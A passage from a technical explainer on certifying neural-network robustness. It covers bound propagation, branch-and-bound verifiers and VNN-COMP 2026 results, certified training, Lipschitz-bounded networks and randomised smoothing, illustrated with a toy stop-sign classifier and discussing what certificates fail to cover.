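Because this limit is negative, it does not prove that the answer is stable. The answer is stable, however, since the true minimum is 0.1. The limit is too low because it combines the smallest sum, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the largest difference, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single input can have both values. In a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer, and the intervals soon become too wide to be useful.

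Linear bound propagation avoids this by expressing each unit as a formula in the original inputs. Within this budget x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so d is exactly x₁ − x₂, and s is exactly x₁ + x₂. Therefore:

score = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 2 · 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1

The x₁ terms cancel, and the calculation proves that the answer is stable.

It gets harder when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative. At ε = 0.14, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.08 and 0.48, so d is no longer a single linear formula. The verifier replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a straight line above it. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, then:

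ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l)

Using this line for d gives a lower limit of −0.02 on the score, but the true minimum is 0.02. The proof fails because the line slightly overestimates d.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier is sound if every requirement it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample (an allowed input that breaks the requirement). Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete.

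Splitting on the ReLU units makes the method complete. At ε = 0.14, the verifier can consider two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then d = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.02.
- If x₁ < x₂, then d = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.22.

Every allowed input belongs to one of these cases, so the answer is stable. The answer is no longer stable at ε = 0.16, because the input (0.6, 0.24) has a score of −0.02.

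| Budget | Lower limit from intervals | Lower limit from linear bounds | True minimum, found by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Each further ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have about 10⁹⁰. Branch-and-bound verifiers avoid most of them by combining splitting with linear bounds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual procedure:

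1. Use linear bounds to calculate a lower limit on the score over the whole region.
2. If the limit is positive, close the case.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU unit and split the case according to whether its input is negative.
4. Treat each new case in the same way. If all cases close, the property is proved. If a case is still negative once every unit is fixed, the property is false.

Fixing one unit usually tightens the bounds on the others, so most branches close long before every unit has been fixed. Ren and colleagues report trees of 163 to 2,535 cases for five networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They also noticed that the lower limit nearly always rises along a branch, so a verifier can make several splits at once and then search back for the point where the branch first closes. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

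No known method is fast for every network. As Brau and colleagues recount, Katz and others proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which all known algorithms can take exponentially long. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose that the puzzle is to make a list of clauses true, each of the form "a or b or not c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and two kinds of term:

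- ReLU(1 − number of true parts in the clause) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only if the variable x is exactly 0 or 1.

An input can make all of these terms zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so a complete verifier that was always fast could solve every such puzzle quickly.

### What current verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers compare their programs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on the 3,373 problems of the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a requirement on the output and a time limit.

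The winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026). It combines branch and bound with linear bounds, which it tightens by adjusting their slopes with gradient steps. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that tries an attack and then linear bounds but never splits the problem, solved 1,551.

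The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
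| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but its set has only 18 problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are hard to verify even at an l-infinity limit of 1/255, because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted, since the proposers of the transformer and ResNet problems had removed inputs that a simple method could already verify.

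The traffic sign readers most closely resemble the car's sign reader. Their designers restricted most weights to +1 or −1 to save computing. The best one classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark uses three photographs per network and five l-infinity budgets from 1 to 15, apparently in brightness steps out of 255. No verifier proved stability in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

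The sentence benchmark represents a sentence and various rewordings of it as lists of 30 numbers each, then takes the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A counterexample may be less serious than it seems, because many points in the box may correspond to no real sentence. A proof is more useful, because it also covers any other rewording whose numbers fall inside the box.

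Some of the benchmarks use more realistic changes than altering each pixel within a fixed limit. One tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an indoor robot's camera moves, and the best verifiers proved that it does in 93 of 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another uses an image generator to shear handwritten digits. Several verifiers settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples, but the proofs cover only the distortions that the generator can produce.

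Verifiers can have bugs, so a claimed proof may be wrong. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN for one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This result deserves some caution because ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, since it leaves out most inputs with counterexamples.

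### A rule for a whole region

Verifiers can also prove rules about how a network behaves in a whole class of situations. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. The network scores five possible instructions and picks the one with the lowest score.

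One of the rules that Katz and others tested in 2017 says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it:

for every input with
- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
- heading at least 3.10 radians (almost directly opposite),
- own speed at least 980 and the other's at least 960 feet per second,

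the score of "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

This is the same kind of calculation as before, with a larger region and a different requirement on the output. Because there are only five inputs, the verifier can also split the region itself into smaller boxes. Ten such rules, some checked on all 45 networks, give 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, these originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47, so even these small and much-studied networks break their rules in a quarter of the cases. SuperSimple proved only 54 of the 139, which shows how much splitting adds to linear bounds.

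Proofs of this kind suit rare inputs well because they require no recorded examples. Two aircraft may hardly ever meet head-on at this distance, but the proof covers every such meeting. In the cell model of Zhao and colleagues, such a proof rules out one kind of error throughout a cell, however rarely inputs from that cell occur in use.

However, somebody has to describe both the region and the rule in terms of the network's inputs. This is easy when the inputs are distances and speeds, but nobody knows how to write "a stop sign half covered in snow" as a set of limits on thousands of pixel values. Proofs about image classifiers therefore mostly concern small changes to particular photographs.

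### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make proofs easier by using the bounds during training. Certified training does this with a loss that is calculated from the bounds and is never lower than the true worst loss, whereas adversarial training uses the loss that an attack finds.

For the toy sign reader at ε = 0.1, with the usual loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), the true worst loss is 0.64, because the lowest score is 0.1. An attack finds a loss of 0.64 or less. The interval limit of −0.1 gives 0.74. Training on this figure teaches the network to keep its intervals narrow as well as to give the right answer, and narrow intervals restrict what it can learn. One recent method, MTL-IBP, reduces this cost by mixing the two losses:

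loss = (1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from intervals)

One of the competition's benchmarks uses six networks trained in this way. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the undecided images to the certified accuracy gives an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy:

| Data and l-infinity budget | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Worst-case accuracy is at most |
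|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures at 8/255 use the same threat model as the main RobustBench ranking, where the most robust network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best certified network here has 57.2% and 35.5%, so a developer who wants proofs loses about 36 percentage points of clean accuracy. Certified training may not explain the whole gap, because the networks also differ in architecture and probably in training data.

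Better proofs could raise the 35.5% to at most 36.8%, because the verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided. They could make more difference for the wide network at 2/255, whose true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%. Small differences between certified networks may be due to chance, because Le and Cao found that certified accuracy can vary widely between networks that differ only in their random starting point.

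### Networks with a limited sensitivity

A verifier may spend minutes on a single image. Lipschitz-bounded networks provide a certificate with every prediction at almost no extra cost. A network F that turns an image into a list of scores has Lipschitz constant L if the scores never move more than L times as far as the image does:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

If L is known, the gap between the two highest scores gives a radius within which the answer cannot change. For the l2 norm, Brau and colleagues state it as:

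certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

Suppose L = 1 and the network gives "stop sign" a score of 3.0 and "speed limit" 2.2. The radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the 3.0 by 0.4 and raises the 2.2 by 0.4. This moves the list of scores by √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57, so the image has to move at least as far. Like most certificates, this one assumes exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that rounding errors can invalidate it.

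The usual way to find L is to multiply the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. Both linear layers of the toy sign reader stretch vectors by up to √2, so L = √2 × 1 × √2 = 2. With a single score, the radius is the score divided by L, or 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius is exact, because lowering x₂ by 0.15, from 0.4 to 0.25, brings the score to zero.

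In an ordinary deep network, the product is usually far too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give L ≈ 1,000,000. Without a small L, a large gap between scores is little evidence of stability. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's highest score on a CIFAR-10 photograph led by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in l2 norm erased that lead. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

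Developers therefore build the network so that every layer has a constant of at most 1. They mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. During training, they can penalise departures from orthogonality, calculate the weights from a formula that produces only orthogonal matrices, or restrict each update so that the matrix stays orthogonal. The loss must also reward large gaps between scores, because otherwise the certified radius is valid but close to zero.

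### A billion parameters

For years these networks were small and did badly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They keep the matrices orthogonal during training with an approximation that takes little compute, and correct the accumulated error after each pass through the data. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, with a step that shifts some features sideways by one position. They prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

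| Data and l2 budget | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 72/255 | 512 million | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results all come from one network, but each ImageNet result comes from a network trained for the perturbation budget being tested. RobustBench uses different budgets, so its robust accuracies are not comparable with these figures.

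The certified budgets are small. On CIFAR-10, a certificate at an l2 budget of 108/255 also covers every l-infinity change up to about 1.9/255. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at that l2 budget, while the best network from certified training reaches 66.0% at the slightly larger l-infinity budget of 2/255. A developer should therefore choose the method according to the changes she expects.

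The gain from size is clearest at the largest budget. At an l2 budget of 1, the previous Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison certified 14.2% of ImageNet images with 51 million parameters, while LipNeXt certified 22.4% with about 40 times as many. At a budget of 36/255, LipNeXt certified only half a point more than BRONet, which had 86 million parameters and had also trained on generated images.

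LipNeXt's ImageNet networks were trained without generated images, which may have limited their accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that, without generated images, increasing a CIFAR-10 network from 64 million to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The larger network reached 54.9% when trained with generated images.

Even with scaling, these certificates do not yet cover the models that most people use. Language models and many image classifiers are transformers, whose attention layers multiply the input by itself and so have no fixed Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Researchers have also certified text classifiers of different designs against a limited number of edits.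 Randomised smoothing does not restrict the model's design in this way, but its certificates hold only with high probability.

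## How can adding random noise certify a prediction?

Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any design, because it uses only the network's predictions. It classifies a photograph by adding different random noise to many copies, running the network on each and returning the most common prediction. If one prediction has a large majority, no small change to the photograph can change the result. The certificate applies only to this majority vote, so an attacker may still be able to fool the network when it runs on a single image.

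The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every colour value. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier g returns:

g(x) = the answer that f gives most often on x + noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. Two earlier papers on the same method had guaranteed the vote only against smaller changes.

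### Why a small shift can't overturn a large majority

Suppose that f answers "stop sign" on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and that an attacker then changes x by δ. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and the copies of the altered photograph form an identical cloud around x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily and the votes can't differ much. The proof looks for the worst case:

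1. All we know about f is its share p in the original cloud. The worst possible f is the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves.
2. It loses the most if it answers "speed limit" wherever the moved cloud is densest relative to the original. For two normal clouds, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "stop sign" on the near side.
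3. Only the noise along δ now matters, and it is an ordinary normal variable. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function. The boundary then lies at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂ reduces the "stop sign" share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the distance in step 3.

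The radius within which the answer cannot change is therefore:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the l2 radius is about 1.16. At worst, a change of length 0.5 could reduce the majority from 99% to 91%, and a change of length 1 to 63%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger l2 radius from p alone, because f might have the worst-case flat boundary. A larger radius requires more information about f. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses a limit on how fast the scores can change.

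### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the program uses 100 noisy copies to identify the likely winner. It uses another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on the winner's share, with 99.9% confidence, and this limit replaces p in the formula. The second step needs fresh copies because reusing those that selected the winner would exaggerate its share. If the limit is not above one half, the program abstains.

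Even a unanimous vote gives only a modest radius. If all n copies agree, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/n), or roughly 1 − 6.9/n, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. With σ = 0.5:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

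A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 1.91 spread evenly over them moves each value by only about 1.25 brightness steps out of 255.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours at that rate. A prediction without a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but so few copies often don't establish which answer is ahead. At σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by pushing the majority close to one half.

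Hu and colleagues, whose Lipschitz-bounded networks give guarantees that hold with certainty, object that smoothing can certify an input that isn't stable. They consider even an error rate below 0.1% too high for security-critical uses, and say that lowering it requires significantly more noisy copies of the input. The increase is smaller than this suggests. For a unanimous vote, reducing the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the certified radius from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it. The objection still holds for anyone who needs absolute certainty.

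### Removing the noise before the vote

More noise gives a larger radius for the same majority, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which reduces the majority. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of unaltered photographs at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1. They had to train the network on noisy images to reach even these accuracies.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided that training by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise, and giving the result to an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but a single large step gave higher accuracy, probably because the extra steps add detail that wasn't in the original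 input.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each entry uses the best noise level for that radius.

| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best other method before 2022 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | Classifier trained on denoising errors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 40% |
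| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 29% |

The denoiser helped most at small radii. Carlini and colleagues say that it beat all earlier methods up to a radius of 2, but in their table an earlier method was slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. At a radius of 1, their 54.3% is far above the 22.4% of LipNeXt, the best Lipschitz-bounded network, though their models were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

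The last column comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). A denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so its output differs from the photographs that the classifier trained on. The researchers searched for noise that made the classifier fail after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. They tested only 100 photographs, which gives each figure a standard error of up to 5 points. The comparison with a classifier trained on randomly chosen noise is more informative, since they evaluated both in the same way. Their method scored 1 to 7 points higher at every radius.

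At higher noise levels, several guided denoising steps can work better than one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly pulls the denoised image towards the original, and accounts for the information used at each step so that the certificate remains valid. On 250 ImageNet photographs, this raised the share classified correctly without abstaining from 38.4% to 46.8% at σ = 1.5, but gave no improvement at σ = 1.

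A denoiser can also remove details the classifier needs. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, ran clean images through a diffusion model at a high noise level. Performance fell by 14% to 33% on classification, segmentation and image retrieval, and by up to 57% on depth estimation. In one picture the denoiser removed a boat. These tests used single denoised images without a vote, so they show the damage from denoising but provide little evidence about certificates. A denoiser that replaces unusual details with typical ones might do the most damage to rare inputs, such as a sign with snow on it, but the experiment did not test this.

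### Varying the noise and reducing the cost

The proof assumes that σ is the same before and after an attacker changes the image. Some images remain recognisable under much more noise than others, which is a reason to choose σ separately for each image, but the attacker's change might then alter σ as well. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that this can invalidate the certificates of some earlier methods.

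*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves the problem by certifying the choice of σ too. One smoothed network chooses the noise level and another classifies the image, and the final radius is the smaller of their two radii. With 10,000 noisy copies, this takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1. On ImageNet, it certified 48.0% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method that varies the noise. But a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 52.4% at that radius, and also did better at radii of 0.5 and 1.5. Varying the noise lets one system cover a wide range of radii, whereas the fixed σ of 0.5 certified nothing at a radius of 2, because with 10,000 copies it can't give a radius above 1.6.

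Three papers from 2026 try to make certificates much cheaper, and each gives up part of the original guarantee:

- Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, treat most of the network as linear near the input and calculate the effect of the noise from that. This cuts the cost nearly tenfold, and up to 494-fold on small devices. But their confidence limit covers only the error from sampling, so a poor linear approximation could still make the radius too large.
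- Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the majority share from the clean image in a single pass. They then subtract a safety margin, measured on held-out images. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and the method pays for its extra training after about 100,000 predictions.
- Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick check, tuned so that it wrongly approves a changed prediction on at most 5% of inputs on average. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the check approved 56% of images using 51 runs of the network each. Ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 2,000.

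Replacing a guarantee for each input with an average one can leave rare inputs unprotected. Ordinary smoothing has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for a snowy stop sign, however rare such signs are. A check that may be wrong on 5% of inputs could wrongly approve every snowy stop sign, since these make up only 0.01% of the total. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not apply to any particular input, class or subgroup. The average guarantees from Park's and Zargarbashi's teams also assume that the clean inputs in use resemble the held-out ones, so distribution shift can invalidate these guarantees.

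### Why l-infinity radii stay small

If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the change has an l2 length of ε√d. An l2 radius of R therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d.

On small images, smoothing can still certify predictions against very small l-infinity changes. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5, which covers every l-infinity change up to 2.3/255. That is about as good as the best network from certified training at 2/255. To cover the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, smoothing needs an l2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% at 1.75, while certified training reached 35.5% at 8/255.

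On ImageNet, the usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 corresponds to an l2 radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius requires σ of about 1.6, even if all 100,000 votes agree. At the slightly lower σ of 1.5, the best method that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested gave the correct answer on fewer than half of the images and was wrong or abstained on the rest. Far fewer images would get a nearly unanimous vote.

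Several papers from 2020 examined whether some other kind of noise would do better:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad class of noise, drawn independently for each value, the largest l-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Within the family of generalised normal distributions, ordinary normal noise is the best choice up to a constant factor.
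- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that protects every possible classifier at l-infinity radius ε must have a typical size proportional to ε√d in 99% of the values. Since pixel values have a fixed range, such noise eventually drowns the image.
- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to every smoothing method that uses only the majority share.

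Cohen and colleagues had been more optimistic, because a sharper image remains recognisable under more noise. If the same scene is photographed at twice the width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double, and the l2 radius doubles with it. But √d doubles too, so even in this favourable case the extra pixels leave the l-infinity radius unchanged.

Methods that measure more than the majority class's share of the vote may avoid these limits. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one, double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. Its inventors proved that it can certify l2 radii that grow in proportion to √d, which would keep the l-infinity radius from shrinking. Another method uses many more statistics of the classifier, but *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*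 reports that it is 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing.

### Patches, rotations and deleted words

The voting argument also works for other alterations if the random copies are made to suit them. For a sticker or patch, each copy can show the network just one narrow strip of the image, a version Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips that are 20 pixels wide, one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 of them. If the network answers "stop sign" for at least 164 strips, it still does so for at least 113 after the attack, and no other answer can get more than 111. The program counts every strip, so this certificate is certain.

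The certificate also holds whatever the patch contains, so it would cover a lump of snow up to 32 pixels wide. It can't cover a sign half hidden by snow if the sign fills the picture, because the snow would then be 112 pixels wide and touch 131 strips, which is enough to decide the vote.

For rotations, the program turns each copy by a random angle. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 99% of the copies agree, the same formula gives a radius of 23 degrees. The high dimension of the image doesn't matter here, because the attacker controls only the angle. In practice the certificate needs an extra margin, because turning a digital image requires recalculating its pixels, so two small turns don't give exactly the same picture as one large turn.

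For text, each copy can keep a few words and delete the rest. Suppose that a spam filter votes on copies that each keep 10 random words of a 100-word message, and a spammer replaces three words. The chance that a copy contains none of the three is:

(90 · 89 · 88)/(100 · 99 · 98) ≈ 73%

The replacements can therefore affect only about 27% of the copies. If the model classified at least 78% of the copies as spam before the change, it will still classify a majority as spam, no matter which three words the spammer replaces or what the new words are.

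If the spammer deletes words instead, the filter receives only the shortened message, so its certificate has to cover every way of putting the missing words back. Zargarbashi and colleagues give this as an example of a general rule that a certificate calculated from the received input must cover the reverse of any change the attacker may make.

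## What does a certificate leave uncovered?

A certificate proves that a network's answer doesn't change within a stated region of inputs. Someone buying a car that uses a network to read road signs wants to know whether it will read them correctly when it runs on the car's own computer. A certificate can be valid without establishing that, for several reasons.

### A stable answer can be wrong

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised smoothing classifier that, like the classifier that answers "dog" to every input, always predicts the same class. That class gets 75% of the votes whatever the picture shows. With noise of σ = 0.5, the usual formula certifies every input at a radius of 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34, even though the classifier is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes.

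Published scores account for this, because certified accuracy counts only correct predictions and would also be 10%. In use, however, the right label is unknown, and the user sees only an answer and a radius. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the truth at prediction time, and that no current method comes close to doing this.

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that an input can receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign lies 0.3 from a flat boundary between "stop sign" and "speed limit", and an attacker moves it 0.8 straight across, to a point 0.5 beyond the boundary. A perfect certifier then returns "speed limit" with a radius of 0.5, larger than the 0.3 that the clean photograph would have received. Altered inputs may tend to get smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary,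 but Cullen and colleagues stress that no theory guarantees this.

However, an attacker who changes the model's answer must always move the photograph further than the certified radius of the altered version. If the altered photograph has a certified radius of R and the original lies within R of it, both must get the same answer. So a user who accepts only predictions certified to at least ε knows that no attack of size ε or less has changed the answer. She still doesn't know whether the model would have classified the original photograph correctly, or whether the attacker stayed within ε.

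Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use a published radius to learn where not to search, and they would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They fear that today's certificates provide more "security theater" than security, because users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and they call for research on it.

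### Changes outside the region

A certificate for one norm gives only limited protection under another. For an image with d values, Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm covers changes in the ℓq norm only up to:

r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

An l-infinity certificate of 8/255 covers l2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker could put the whole change into a single input value. RobustBench's l2 limit of 0.5 is about 16 times as large.

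Ordinary changes can be far larger than any of these radii. Suppose a photograph contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, 100 pixels tall. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 300 colour values by their full range, an l2 change of about 17. A person would hardly notice, but the smoothing results for ImageNet went only as far as a radius of 3. Rotating the sign or adding fog also changes thousands of values.

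Certificates for test photographs don't cover a photograph of an unusual object, such as a moose on the road, because it isn't a slightly altered version of any test photograph. A network that certifies every input as it arrives may certify its answer for the moose photograph, but that answer could be wrong.

Researchers can partly fix this by certifying other changes they can describe mathematically, such as rotations, patches, deleted words and small camera movements. Cullen and colleagues add that most certificates cover only altered inputs, not other attacks such as planting behaviour in the model during training.

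### From test inputs to new ones

Ideally, a developer would verify the region around every relevant input. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that "relevant" has no formal definition, so researchers usually verify the regions around a set of test inputs instead. Lipschitz-bounded and smoothed networks avoid part of this problem because they can certify each new input. A verifier that takes minutes per image can't do this in a moving car, so its user has to rely on the results for the test inputs.

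Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, observe that certified accuracy estimates the probability that the model will classify a new input correctly and that the input can be certified. When new inputs come from the same source as the test set, ordinary statistics give the margin of error. For example, if a verifier certifies 6,000 of 10,000 test photographs, the probability is 60%, give or take one percentage point at 95% confidence. If it certifies 60 of 100, the margin is almost ten points.

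Under distribution shift, the existing proofs remain valid because they concern the network, not the source of the photographs, but the 60% certification rate no longer applies. If the verifier can certify 62% of clear photographs and 10% of foggy ones, it would certify 36% in a region where half the photographs are foggy.

Research on global robustness seeks guarantees that don't depend on a test set. The strictest version requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same answer. No useful classifier can meet this requirement over a continuous range of inputs, because there are always inputs just on either side of a decision boundary. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore consider only confident predictions. They require two nearby inputs to get the same answer only if the network is confident about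 both. This is weaker than an earlier definition, which required that no small change alter a confident answer.

The toy sign reader with two inputs shows how such a proof can work. Its answer is "stop sign" when this score is positive:

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

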